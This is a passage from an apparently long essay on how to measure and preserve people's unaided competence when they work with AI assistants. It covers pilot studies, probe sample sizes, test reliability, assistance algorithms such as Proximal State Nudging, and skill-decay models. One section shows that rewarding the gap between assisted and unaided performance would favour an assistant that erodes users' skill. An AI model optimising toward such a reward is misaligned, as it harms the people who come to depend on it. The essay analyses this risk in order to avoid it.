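Airline pilots are closer to the caseworker's situation, because automation does much of their work and an examiner can turn it off. In 2009, Ebbatson noted in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* that the worry about fading skills rested on anecdote and little objective evidence. Five years later, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested those skills more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to Inside Science, in one condition the autopilot was off and the pilots steered by the computer's instructions. In another, those instructions were off too and the pilots worked out their directions from the instruments. In the last, all the automation was off. Flight Safety Foundation reports that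 the researchers scored the share of tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practiced these skills. The pilots were weaker at mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that the more worrying problems appeared with everything switched off, when crews had to work out and update the aircraft's position in their heads. A test that turned off only the autopilot could have missed these problems.

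The caseworker's probes could also use stages. In some, the assistant would name the rule that applies and leave the decision to her, and in others it would be off. If she scores 90% with the rule named and 80% with the assistant off, ten percentage points of her errors come from failing to notice which rule applies. Only the 80% is $C$, but the comparison shows what she needs to practice. It would not show that the assistant caused the problem. The simulator session has the same limit, because a single session doesn't measure how the same pilots flew years earlier.

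Regular pilot assessments may not fill that gap. The Flight Safety Foundation says airlines once evaluated pilots on manual flying but now rely heavily on how well they manage the automated systems. Managing automation is a skill worth testing, but a score earned with the automation running measures assisted performance.

### How many probes it takes

On twenty probes, the caseworker's score has the nine-point standard error mentioned earlier ($\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 20}$), so scores of 70% and 90% would both be unremarkable. To detect a fall from accuracy $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent probes needed on each occasion is roughly

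$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a fall from 80% to 75%, this gives about 1,090 before and 1,090 after.

| Fall in accuracy | Probes on each occasion | Time for one person at one probe per working day | People needed at 20 probes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 1.2 years | 15 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 4.4 years | 55 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 102 years | 1,280 |

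The third column covers a single reading, and the caseworker's skill would change long before she had finished the second.

A reward computed for each person is therefore mostly noise. Suppose a person's unaided accuracy falls by ten points over a year, a serious loss, and the training process rewards or penalizes the assistant each month for the change in her score on twenty probes. The true change is about 0.8 points a month, and the standard error of the measured change is nearly 13. In months when her score changes, the reward would have the right sign about 53% of the time. Rewarding the score itself is less noisy, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ its nine-point standard error still adds 4.5 points of noise to the objective, more than the three-point difference between the two assistants in the first section.

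Airport data show how many probes it takes merely to rank people. Psychologists call a score reliable to the extent that differences between people's scores reflect real differences between the people. Formally, reliability is $r = \sigma_T^2 / (\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2)$, where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of true ability across people and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance due to measurement error. Making a test $k$ times longer changes a reliability of $r_1$ to

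$$r_2 = \frac{k r_1}{1 + (k-1) r_1}$$

which is the Spearman–Brown formula. Buser and colleagues found that it described the airport's scores well, and they used it to work out how many projected threats each screener would need to see in half a year.

| | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Last half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
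| Average of eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

The usual minimum reliability is 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 for making decisions about individuals. In the last half-year, no airport screener saw enough images to reach a reliability of 0.9. If caseworkers' true accuracies had a standard deviation of six percentage points, twenty probes per caseworker would give a reliability of about 0.3, and a hundred would give about 0.7. These figures are similar to those for the airport screeners.

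The requirement doubled over the four years, even though measurement error shrank, because hit rates rose toward the maximum. Screeners then differed less, so the same test distinguished them less well. This would be a problem for someone deciding who needs retraining, but a developer who only needs average accuracy for the objective should look at the standard error instead.

Pooling answers across people makes that average much easier to estimate. Fifty-five caseworkers answering twenty probes each supply the 1,090 probes needed, if we ignore the resemblance between one person's answers. With the six-point spread and different people tested on the two occasions, this resemblance raises the requirement to about 1,560 probes from 78 people. Testing the same people twice removes their stable differences from the comparison. When there are many users, giving one probe each to many people is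 more efficient than giving many probes to a few. One probe from each of 10,000 caseworkers gives an average with a standard error of 0.4 points.

A developer could test how the assistant's behavior affects people's decision skill by randomly giving half of those 10,000 people an assistant that answers at once and the other half one that first asks for their own view. After some months, one probe per person would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.2 points between the groups. Because the result compares two whole versions of the assistant, it can help the developer choose between them but can't be used to score individual answers.

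Adaptive testing, in which a computer picks each case based on how the person did on earlier ones, saves fewer probes on yes-or-no decisions than the simplest statistical model of test answers predicts. In that model, a case is most informative about a person's ability when she has an even chance of getting it right, and choosing such cases would cut the 1,090 probes to about 760. But the model assumes that someone who doesn't know the answer gets it wrong, and a guess on a yes-or-no decision is right half the time. With guessing included, the most informative cases are those she gets right about 81% of the time, which is already the caseworker's average. Adaptive selection would still avoid files that are trivial or hopeless for her, but getting the full saving would require asking her for something harder to guess, such as the amount of the benefit. Adaptive selection also changes the ordinary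 mix of files, so the developer has to rely on the statistical model to convert the result back into $C$.

### How a probe changes what it measures

A probe also gives people practice. Recalling a rule without help strengthens memory of it, often more than rereading it does, and feedback adds to the effect. Airports want this effect, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016) lists keeping screeners' skills sharp among the purposes of projected threats. But it makes the rising hit rates in the European data hard to interpret. Buser and colleagues could not separate better detection from growing familiarity with the images, of which the airport had to replace only about a tenth each year.

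The practice effect can seriously distort an assistant's training because it probably varies with the assistant. A caseworker whose assistant always gives finished answers may get no unaided practice except the twenty probes a month. A caseworker whose assistant asks for her view before answering practices on every file, so she gains little from twenty more. The probes would then raise $M$ most for the assistant that leaves people with the least to do. If the developer removes the probes after training, the first caseworker's skill will decline further than the developer would have expected from her scores.

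A randomized trial can measure the size of this effect by giving some caseworkers twenty probes a month and others two, then testing everyone on the same new files at the end of the year. If frequent probes preserve skill, it makes sense to keep them in the product as regular practice. $M$ would then reflect the conditions people actually work under.

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Screeners at the European airport knew about the monitoring. Frequent fictional threats also keep them more alert than they would be if they saw only real weapons, since people tend to miss things that almost never appear. Covert tests are meant to keep people from changing their behavior, but they are hard to keep secret. GAO reports that when a contractor repeated covert tests at 40 airports for the TSA, the US agency responsible for airport screening, screeners did worse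 than when local TSA staff had run the tests. The earlier pass rates were therefore probably too high. Officials suspected that screeners had recognized the local tests. Local managers struggled to find role players whom nobody knew, and some relied on new hires or other government employees.

How examiners run a test can also change the scores. First-attempt pass rates in the TSA's annual certification dipped in 2010 and rose by a similar amount in 2015. TSA officials attributed the dip to in-house examiners who scored less flexibly than the contractor they replaced, and the rise to practice runs and a schedule spread over the year. Neither explanation involves a change in how well screeners could do the job.

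A caseworker will notice that the assistant is missing, so a probe can never be fully covert. She may slow down and take more care than she would on an ordinary day without it, or take less care if she knows that a colleague will catch her mistakes. Real outages offer a comparison. If caseworkers spend twelve minutes on a probe and seven on a similar file when the system is down, the probe score is probably too high. Disguising probes as outages would make the two more alike, but it would mean lying to staff, who would likely find out.

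Some people may do badly on purpose. Airports sometimes reward or penalize screeners according to their scores, which gives those screeners a reason to try. A caseworker, however, gains by failing if a low score brings her more help from the assistant or a lighter caseload. If 5% of caseworkers guessed at random on yes-or-no probes, the average would drop from 80% to 78.5%, which is more than the 0.4-point standard error from 10,000 people. A larger sample would not reduce this bias. The developer can reduce the temptation by keeping individual scores from both the employer and the live assistant, and can look for answers that came too fast for anyone to have read the file.

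### Assistants that leave room for learning

Some researchers have gone further and built the difference between assisted and unaided performance into the assistant's decisions. The forerunner of this work is Bragg and Brunskill's *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020). They wanted assistance that supports performance while letting people learn or keep a skill. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, uses Q-values, which estimate the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given situation. When the learner chooses an action, the assistant compares that action's Q-value with the best action's. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the assistant may override the learner, with a probability that grows with the difference. The assistant lets small mistakes through, so the learner sees their consequences, but it usually blocks the worst ones.

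The rule never measures competence. It relies on people learning from the mistakes they are allowed to make, and it needs good estimates of how serious each mistake is. Srivastava and colleagues object that it also assumes learners update their behavior like a Q-learning program, which real people may not do. Their method, Proximal State Nudging, uses data to estimate where a learner has the most to gain. They built it for tasks in which a person and a machine share the controls, such as driving.

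1. The system records whole episodes that the learner completes with assistance and whole episodes without it.

2. From these it fits two predictors. For any situation $s$, such as a position and speed on a racetrack, one predicts the reward the learner will go on to earn with help and the other the reward without help. The difference, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the learnability estimate $\phi(s)$. It draws on an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that people learn best on tasks they can do with help but not yet alone.

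3. A planner looks a short way ahead and generates several possible sequences of situations. It scores each sequence $\tau$, of length $T$, by
$$J(\tau) = w_1 \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \phi(s_i) + w_2 R(\tau)$$
where $R$ is the task reward and both weights are 0.5. The assistant then takes the first action of the best sequence.

4. In situations with high learnability the assistant gives less help. If its normal share of control is $\alpha$, it uses $\alpha(1 - \phi(s))$, so that learners can tell which results come from their own actions.

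5. As the learner changes, the system collects new episodes and estimates $\phi$ again.

Srivastava and colleagues first tested this on LunarLander, a simple game in which the player lands a spacecraft, using learning programs in place of people. The system collected new assisted and unaided episodes every 30 episodes. After 300 episodes, these simulated students earned more reward alone and landed successfully more often than students who had trained with Stochastic Q-Bumpers, with two other kinds of shared control, or with no help. Their assisted scores were comparable to those with Stochastic Q-Bumpers, and they crashed less during training than students without help. The learnability estimates also looked sensible, as they were low directly beneath the starting point, where landing was easy, and at the far edge, where the student would probably fail with or without help.

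They then ran two studies in a driving simulator, each with 30 people split into three groups of ten. In both, participants drove unaided, practiced, and then drove unaided again. One group practiced with Proximal State Nudging, another with ordinary blended control in which the machine supplied 80% of the input, and the third with no assistance.

In the racing study, people who practiced with nudging improved their lap times about five times as much as those who practiced with blended control. The nudging group also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practiced alone. The researchers had asked for fast laps, and the people who practiced alone improved their lap times most, significantly more than the nudging group. The nudging group did better than the solo group on smoothness and on similarity to an expert's driving.

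In the parallel-parking study, nudging produced the largest average improvements, but the statistically strong results came mainly from a starting angle that participants had not seen before. The paper's claim of gains up to seven times those of blended control comes from this new angle. Such a ratio can be large simply because the blended group hardly improved. The result is still encouraging because it tests near transfer. Nudging also led to significantly fewer collisions during practice than driving alone, though blended control was safer still.

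With ten people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is several times the typical effect in the previous section. The session lasted about an hour, so the study also couldn't measure how much of the improvement people would have kept the next day.

The learners' feelings would have been a poor guide to how much they learned. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), an earlier racing study by several of the same researchers, participants rated skill-focused help as significantly more challenging than stronger assistance, but no more or less helpful. One participant struggled during practice and didn't feel they were improving, but then noticed better steering in the unaided trials.

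### A gap is not competence

The learnability estimate depends on unaided performance but does not rise with it. In the driving studies, Srivastava and colleagues expected people to learn slowly, so they estimated learnability beforehand from other novices and treated it as fixed for the session. The estimate therefore did not track the participants' own skill. It indicated where beginners tend to do better with help than without.

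The gap may also be wide where the learner has little chance of improving. In LunarLander the machine had only a 10% share of control, so its help couldn't save a hopeless position and the gap there was small. In the driving studies the machine had an 80% share in the assisted runs. That is enough for a position far beyond the learner's ability to end well, which makes the gap large whether or not she could learn to handle it. The caseworker's assistant is right on 96% of cases by itself, so the gap would likewise be widest on the files the caseworker understands least, including some she would never master.

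The more serious problem appears if a developer takes the gap as a long-run goal. Put $Q - C$ in place of $C$ in the assistance objective, and the quantity to maximize becomes

$$Q + \lambda(Q - C) = (1 + \lambda)Q - \lambda C$$

Rewarding the gap subtracts unaided competence from the objective. The caseworker's gap is 12 points when she scores 92% with the assistant and 80% alone. If she forgets enough to score 70% alone, the gap grows to 22 points, and if she improves to 90%, it shrinks to 2. For the two assistants in the first section, at $\lambda = 0.5$, the total is 1.03 when users fall to 70% alone and 0.95 when they stay at 80%, so training would favor the assistant that leaves people less able to work without it.

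Proximal State Nudging does not pursue this goal. Its planner uses the gap to choose where the learner should practice, assuming that practice there will narrow it. The planner looks only a short distance ahead. In LunarLander it looked three steps ahead, too few to gain from making a student worse over many sessions. The danger would come from extending the planning horizon to months, or from choosing between versions of the assistant by the total learnability they produce.

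A safer long-run reward is the change in unaided performance from one period to the next. Added up over time, the changes cancel except for the endpoints,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} (C_{t+1} - C_t) = C_N - C_0$$

so an assistant can increase the total only by leaving people more competent at the end than they were at the start. The unaided episodes that Proximal State Nudging already collects could supply the scores. A lander simulation can produce thousands of them overnight, whereas a caseworker at one probe per working day would need more than four years for a single reading precise enough to detect a five-point loss.

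## Estimating how a person would have decided without help

Unaided tests are slow and use up working time, so a developer would like to learn more from the far more numerous cases that people decide with the assistant turned on. That requires estimating the decision the person would have made alone, which nobody observed.

The case-level counterfactual is what a person would have decided on a given case today if the assistant had given no help. The training objective requires the history-level counterfactual from the first section, which is the person's competence today after a different history of assistance. In the example of the two assistants, people who had spent a year with the one that gives finished answers scored 92% with it and 70% alone, so switching it off today lowers their score by 22 points. Users of the one that asks for their view first scored 80% alone, so a year with the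 assistant that gives finished answers left people's unassisted scores 10 points lower than a year with the other. A developer who wants to know how the assistant affected people's skill needs this 10-point difference, which switching the assistant off for a day doesn't measure.

### What randomization can recover

Nobody can observe both sides of either comparison for one person. Once the caseworker has read the assistant's advice on a file, she can't decide that file as if she hadn't. If the system withholds the advice, we can observe her unaided decision but not her assisted one. She also spent the past year either with the assistant or without it, so we can't observe how skilled she would be now if she had done the other.

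Averages are easier to estimate. If the system withholds help on files it picks at random, her accuracy on those files estimates what she would have scored alone on the rest. With enough withheld files, this gives $C$ even for a single person, but it can't give that person's history-level counterfactual. Estimating the average of that counterfactual across people requires a trial like the one proposed in the previous section, which assigns people at random to different assistants for some months and then tests them alone. Giving everyone each assistant in turn would be a poor substitute, because the earlier assistant's effect on their skill would carry over into the later period.

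A developer can do both at once by giving each of two groups of caseworkers a different assistant for a year and withholding help on 1% of files in each group. The withheld share should stay small because each file a caseworker decides alone gives her practice, which changes her history.

Selecting the files at random matters because people don't choose at random which ones to decide alone. Suppose half of the caseworker's files are easy and half are hard, and that alone she gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Her competence is 80%. If she keeps the easy files and gives the hard ones to the assistant, her unaided accuracy in the log would be 95%. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) points out that when learners choose which tasks to do alone, their skill is not identified from submitted work, meaning that even unlimited data of that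 kind would not be enough to determine it.

### One score, two possible caseworkers

Even perfect records of assisted accuracy can't determine the caseworker's competence, $C$. If she copies the assistant on a share $r$ of files and decides the others alone, an assisted accuracy of 92% fits both $C = 80\%$ with $r = 0.75$ and $C = 60\%$ with $r = 0.89$, as the first section showed. Recording more assisted decisions would make the 92% estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these two cases.

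How often a caseworker agrees with the assistant hardly helps either, because she may have reached the same answer herself. If every decision is a yes or a no, and the caseworkers' own errors are unrelated to the assistant's, the stronger caseworker agrees with it on 94% of files and the weaker one on 95%. Other data distinguish the two much better.

| | $C = 80\%$, $r = 0.75$ | $C = 60\%$, $r = 0.89$ |
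|---|---|---|
| Right, with the assistant on | 92% | 92% |
| Agrees with the assistant | 94% | 95% |
| Right when the assistant is wrong | 20% | 7% |
| First answer right, before seeing advice | 80% | 60% |

The assistant's errors are informative because she can be right on those files only by deciding for herself. Write $P_1$ for her accuracy when the assistant is right and $P_0$ for her accuracy when it is wrong. Then

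$$P_1 = r + (1 - r)\,C, \qquad P_0 = (1 - r)\,C$$

Subtracting gives $r = P_1 - P_0$, and then $C = P_0 / (1 - r)$. For the stronger caseworker, $P_1$ is 95% and $P_0$ is 20%, which gives back $r = 0.75$ and $C = 80\%$.

This method needs roughly 1,000 to 1,500 files with a trustworthy answer key, because the assistant errs on only 4% of files and it takes some 40 to 60 errors to tell the two caseworkers apart reliably. The method also assumes that the assistant's errors fall on files of ordinary difficulty. If she would correctly decide only half of the files with those errors on her own, the formula puts her competence at 73% when it is really 80%.

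Asking her for an answer before she sees the advice is far more efficient, because about 40 first answers would be enough. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers have the person's own prediction from before the advice, so that they can compare her final decisions with the best possible combination of her judgment and the AI's. But a caseworker who has to answer first on every file gets practice on every file, so the measurement changes how much practice she has had. She may also give a careless first answer because she knows she can revise it.

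About 40 probes would also distinguish the caseworkers from one another, and they can be used to calibrate a statistical model that estimates how a caseworker would have decided her assisted files without help.

### Estimating ability from answers

Most such models start from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring tests. It treats ability as a hidden number and supposes that the chance of a right answer depends on how far the ability exceeds the difficulty of the question. A common version is

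$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(z - b)}}$$

where $z$ is the person's ability, $b$ the question's difficulty, and $a$ its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates able people from less able ones. If $a = 1$ and the caseworker's ability is 1.39, she has an 80% chance on a file of difficulty 0, 50% on one of difficulty 1.39, and 94% on one of difficulty −1.39. When many people answer overlapping sets of questions, the model can estimate everybody's ability and every question's difficulty together. Averaging her chances over the ordinary mix of files turns $z$ back into $C$.

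This helps when a caseworker chooses which files to decide alone. If she chooses only easy ones, the model accounts for their difficulty, so a high score on them doesn't by itself lead to a high estimate of her ability. But this requires already knowing how difficult the files are, from people who decided them without help. And if she also chooses files for reasons the model doesn't include, such as having seen a similar one last week, the estimate will still be too high.

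Many decisions need more than one skill, so a model of those decisions has to include how the skills combine. In a compensatory model, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. In a non-compensatory model, the person needs every skill, so the probabilities of success on each are multiplied. Deciding a benefits file looks non-compensatory, because being good at applying rules doesn't help a caseworker with a rule she hasn't noticed. If she notices the relevant rule 89% of the time and applies it correctly 90% of those times, she gets about 80% of files right.

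The choice between a compensatory and a non-compensatory model matters more for measuring skill than for predicting answers. Tamano and Mochihashi (2023), in *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, cite simulations in which a compensatory model, fitted to non-compensatory data, badly underestimated the stronger skill of people who were strong in one skill and weak in another. Earlier simulations had found little difference between the two kinds of model, especially when people's skills were correlated. That may not hold for people who work with an assistant, because an assistant that does the noticing for them for a year would leave them with the uneven skills that a compensatory model measures badly.

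### When the independent decision is hidden

*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) extended item response theory to people who see the advice together with the problem, so researchers never observe their own first answer. Sixty people recruited online sorted 256 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. An AI's suggestions were on the screen from the start for 192 pictures, and the other 64 had none.

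The unassisted pictures tell the model how able each person is and how difficult each picture is. From these it calculates the probability $\theta$ that a given person would classify a given picture correctly alone. For assisted pictures, the researchers assumed that people form their own answer, keep it if the AI agrees, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability $\alpha$. This gives

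$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{AI right}) = \theta + (1 - \theta)\,\alpha, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{AI wrong}) = \theta\,(1 - \alpha)$$

The model estimates $\theta$ from the unassisted pictures, which lets it estimate $\alpha$ from the assisted answers. $\alpha$ can vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the quality of the AI.

To check the result, the researchers had 75 other people answer each picture alone before seeing the AI's suggestion, so that they could observe every switch. The inferred and observed patterns were similar, though not identical in size. In both experiments, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate overall. Accuracy with help was also about the same whether or not people had to answer first. For example, it was 68% and 65% with the best AI, and 57% and 56% with the worst.

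The check covers how a group uses advice, so it doesn't show that the model correctly predicted what a particular person would have answered on a particular picture. Boidot, who has worked on a revised version of the model, thinks its table of switching probabilities needs refinement to explain unexpected results.

Measuring retained competence raises a further problem, because people who use the assistant differently can get the same scores. The equations are the same as the caseworker's, with $\theta$ for $C$ and $\alpha$ for $r$. A person who copies the assistant on 75% of files without thinking scores the same as one who thinks about every file and gives way on 75% of disagreements. The second person will probably keep more skill because they practice on every file, but their current scores don't show this.

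The model also holds ability constant, which is reasonable for recognizing bears and chairs during one session but not for a year of casework. Suppose a developer measures the caseworker's unassisted accuracy at 80% in January, and by December it has dropped to 70%. If her assisted accuracy is still 92%, a developer who uses the January figure will calculate that she still copies the assistant on 75% of files. In fact she copies on 85%, and the calculation does not reflect her loss of skill. Repeated probes would keep the estimate of her ability current.

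Other methods of estimating what a person would have decided alone also rely on decisions made without help. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) first models how people decide alone and then how each form of assistance shifts the decision. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) fits a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to a person's past decisions and uses it to predict how she would do on similar cases. Because one person supplies few decisions, the method then has her correct the rules. Her corrections add information, but they also make the estimate depend partly on her beliefs about how she decides, and people who use AI often misjudge their own performance.

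### Following ability over time

Knowledge tracing drops the assumption that ability stays constant. It updates an estimate of what a learner knows after each answer, and tutoring software uses the result to choose the next exercise. (Developers can also use it as a reward when they train a tutoring model.) In the classic Bayesian version, a learner either has mastered a skill or hasn't. If $m$ is the current probability of mastery, $s$ the chance of a slip by someone who has mastered it, and $g$ the chance of a lucky guess by someone who hasn't, a right answer changes $m$ to

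$$m' = \frac{m\,(1 - s)}{m\,(1 - s) + (1 - m)\,g}$$

Another step then raises the probability a little to allow for learning from the exercise.

Suppose the tracer estimates a 70% chance that the caseworker has mastered a rule, with $s = 0.1$ and $g = 0.5$ because she could guess a yes-or-no decision. One right answer raises the estimate to 81%, and five in a row raise it to 98% even before any allowance for learning. If she copied all five from the assistant, they contain no information about her, yet the estimate is now 98% for a skill she has never been observed using. A tracer for assisted work therefore has to account for who produced each answer.

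Tutoring platforms log every step of a student's work, so they can often tell how the student would have done without help. Fan found no equivalent for the general-purpose assistants that students now mostly use. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues Using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2025) tried to apply knowledge tracing, which estimates what a student knows from their earlier answers, to ordinary conversation. They used two sets of mathematics tutoring dialogues and had GPT-4o mark each student reply as right or wrong and list the skills needed to answer correctly. They then trained a smaller language model to predict from the conversation so far whether the student's next reply would be right, and it significantly outperformed existing methods.

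These predictions are about performance during tutoring, when a student may reply correctly because the tutor has just given a hint. The researchers also had no public dataset that followed the same students from one dialogue to the next, so they couldn't trace skill beyond a single conversation. They got better predictions by averaging a student's mastery of the required skills than by multiplying, although averaging makes the compensatory assumption that Tamano and Mochihashi warn about. The two findings are compatible because a model can predict the next answer well and still be wrong about the underlying skills. Training on $M$ requires accurate estimates of those skills.

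Forgetting needs a term of its own. Tamano and Mochihashi suggest including the factor

$$2^{-\Delta t / h}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since the person last practiced the skill and $h$ is the half-life of the memory. With a half-life of 60 days, the factor is 0.71 after 30 days and 0.25 after 120. For the caseworker, the clock should start from the last file on which she used the rule herself, and the assistant's log records only that somebody used it.

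### An experiment with optional help

Wu and colleagues measured people's unaided ability before and after a period of assisted work and examined what in that period predicted the change. They recruited 150 American adults with university degrees and kept 124 after excluding inattentive participants and some others. Each puzzle had six objects and five clues that determined their order. People first solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes. In the second phase, which lasted 20 minutes, some people could click a button that showed the correct place of one object. Everyone worked alone again in the third phase.

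Each correct puzzle earned one point. People could press a button to request help from an "AI", which was a simulation that was always right. A random draw determined whether each request deducted 0.1 points (43 people) or 0.18 points (39 people). The remaining 42 people had no button.

The researchers scored people by the number of objects they placed correctly per minute. When they predicted third-phase scores from second-phase scores, the predictions were on average 0.22 too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for those who had not. The errors of a fitted line average zero over everyone, so an overestimate for one group requires an underestimate for the other. The gap between the two errors is therefore more informative than either one alone. It was 0.37 objects per minute, or about a tenth of what people typically scored at the end. A measure that treats assisted scores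 as skill would overstate the skill of people who used help, relative to those who did not, by that amount.

That comparison isn't randomized, because people chose whether to ask. Seventy-five people never asked, including 33 of the 82 who had the button. They may have been more confident or more interested in the puzzles, and might have done better under any conditions.

The randomized comparison provides only weak evidence. Scores rose by 1.95 objects per minute among people with no help button, by 1.66 where help was expensive, and by 1.32 where it was cheap. We would expect this order if help displaced learning, but the difference between no button and cheap help was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. If help made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in five. Requests averaged 6.7 with cheap help and 3.3 with expensive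 help, and even this effect of price was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level.

In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had previously had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who had had none. $C$ as defined here measures decision quality, so it would show this slowdown as a loss only if slow work left files undecided.

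To look beyond the raw scores, the researchers fitted a latent ability model, which treats accuracy and speed as two noisy signs of one hidden ability. For person $i$, with ability $\theta_{i1}$ before and $\theta_{i3}$ after,

$$\theta_{i3} = \theta_{i1} + \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \alpha_0 + \alpha_\theta\,\theta_{i1} + \alpha_S\,S_i + \text{noise}$$

Here $S_i$ is the solo share, the fraction of time on each puzzle that the person spent working before first asking for help, averaged over the second phase. People who started weaker gained more, and so did people with a larger solo share (coefficient 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). The number of requests did not explain the change in skill. When the researchers used it in place of solo share, the coefficient was 0.0004 (interval −0.122 to 0.124).

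This makes sense, since someone who struggles with a puzzle for two minutes before asking for help has practiced more than someone who asks at once, even if both ask equally often. But the evidence is thin. The 75 of 124 people who never asked all have a solo share of 100%, so the result depends heavily on comparing people who chose help with those who didn't or couldn't. When the researchers added the price of help to the model, the coefficient fell to 0.114 and its interval included zero.

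Solo share also improved predictions only slightly. The researchers tested the model on people they had left out when fitting it. With solo share, its error in predicting final accuracy was 0.81, compared with about 1 for predicting the average score for everyone. The error was 0.83 when the number of requests replaced solo share and 0.89 with neither, and the paper calls these differences modest. Every version left most of the variation between people unexplained, so the model would be a poor basis for rewarding an assistant according to one person's estimated skill.

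As in the Turkish trial, people chose how much of the thinking to do themselves. Only the availability and price of help were randomized. A better test would lock the button for the first minute, either on a random half of each person's puzzles or on every puzzle for half of the people. The second design would show whether making people wait improves their later unaided scores, although some would presumably not use the minute to think.

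### Projecting skill forward

Between tests, a developer could use a model of how skill grows and fades to estimate where $C$ has gone. Huang and Vishnoi describe a learner by her skill $\theta$, from 0 to 1, and the share $p$ of tasks she hands to the AI. In their main version,

$$\dot\theta = \theta(1 - \theta)\left[(1 - p)(1 - \theta) - \Delta\,p\,\theta\right]$$

where the dot means rate of change. Tasks she does herself raise her skill, by less as she approaches perfection. Tasks she hands over lower it, and $\Delta$ is the strength of this decay relative to learning. If $p$ stays fixed, skill settles at

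$$\theta_\infty = \frac{1 - p}{1 - p + \Delta p}$$

For someone who always hands over 75% of her tasks, the result depends almost entirely on $\Delta$.

| Strength of decay, $\Delta$ | Long-run skill |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.14 |

Huang and Vishnoi use $\Delta = 2$ in their illustrations. They also show how to estimate $\Delta$ from repeated tests, but their worked example, which gives 2.38, uses invented data.

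The forecast changes again if people adjust how much they hand over. In the full model, $p$ rises whenever the AI does better than the learner and falls whenever it does worse. The learner ends up either doing everything herself with perfect skill or handing everything over with none, and small differences at the start can decide which. A better AI makes the loss of skill more likely, because the learner needs more skill to outperform it.

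On the model's scale, where the error rate is $(1 - \theta)^2$, the caseworker's 80% accuracy corresponds to a skill of 0.55 and the assistant's 96% to 0.80. Suppose she starts by handing over 75% of files and $\Delta$ is 0.1. The model predicts that her skill will rise to 0.77, or about 95% accuracy, if she never changes that share, but that she will lose her skill completely if she adjusts it in response to the assistant's results. The Los Angeles caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot's accuracy barely matched its actual accuracy, so real people may adjust much less smoothly than the full model assumes.

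The complete loss of skill also results from the simplification. Zero skill on this scale means getting every file wrong, whereas someone who guesses on yes-or-no decisions gets half of them right. Huang and Vishnoi's more general equation allows a minimum skill above zero. In another variant, people learn something from the AI's answers, as the students at Middlebury College seem to have done. If that learning is as strong as the decay, the caseworker who hands everything over ends up at a skill of 0.40, or 64% accuracy.

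*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) treats forgetting differently. It extends the mastered-or-not model behind knowledge tracing to a series of skill levels. People move up at a rate that depends on their effort and drop back at a constant rate, however much they practice. With only two levels, if people move up at rate $\lambda$ and drop back at rate $\mu$, the share on the upper level settles at $\lambda / (\lambda + \mu)$. That share is 75% if $\lambda$ is three times $\mu$, and 50% if an assistant reduces effort so much that $\lambda$ falls to $\mu$. When the AI is fully reliable, more assistance in this model always means less effort and lower skill, but if forgetting is slow enough, nearly everyone reaches the top level anyway.

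The models disagree even about whether a better AI is good or bad for learning. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), workers learn from the gap between their own performance and the AI's, so a more capable AI can give an involved worker more to learn. Workers in this model also learn most from a system that usually works and occasionally fails. All these papers derive their results from assumptions about learning and forgetting that still need testing on real workers.

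The colonoscopy study shows that two measurements are too few to predict how far unaided skill will fall. Singh and colleagues report that the endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had routinely used it. Assuming for now that lost skill caused the whole fall, at least two different curves fit these measurements exactly. If the rate drops by the same proportion in the next period of equal length, it will be 17.7%. If it is levelling off toward a floor of 20%, it will be 20.7%, and most of the decline has already happened.

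A third measurement would distinguish between these two curves, but it wouldn't show how much of the change came from lack of practice. To measure that, a developer would have to randomly assign groups of people to hand over different shares of their work to the assistant, and test each group several times without help.

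## Judging competence from interaction logs

All the methods so far require people to decide some cases alone. The company that runs an assistant already has logs of every conversation, and could avoid much of this testing if those logs showed who was keeping their skill. A log proxy is a feature of the logs, such as how often a person asks outright for the answer, used to estimate competence. To be useful in training, a proxy must predict how well people later do alone, and keep doing so after the assistant changes.

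### What a log contains and how researchers code it

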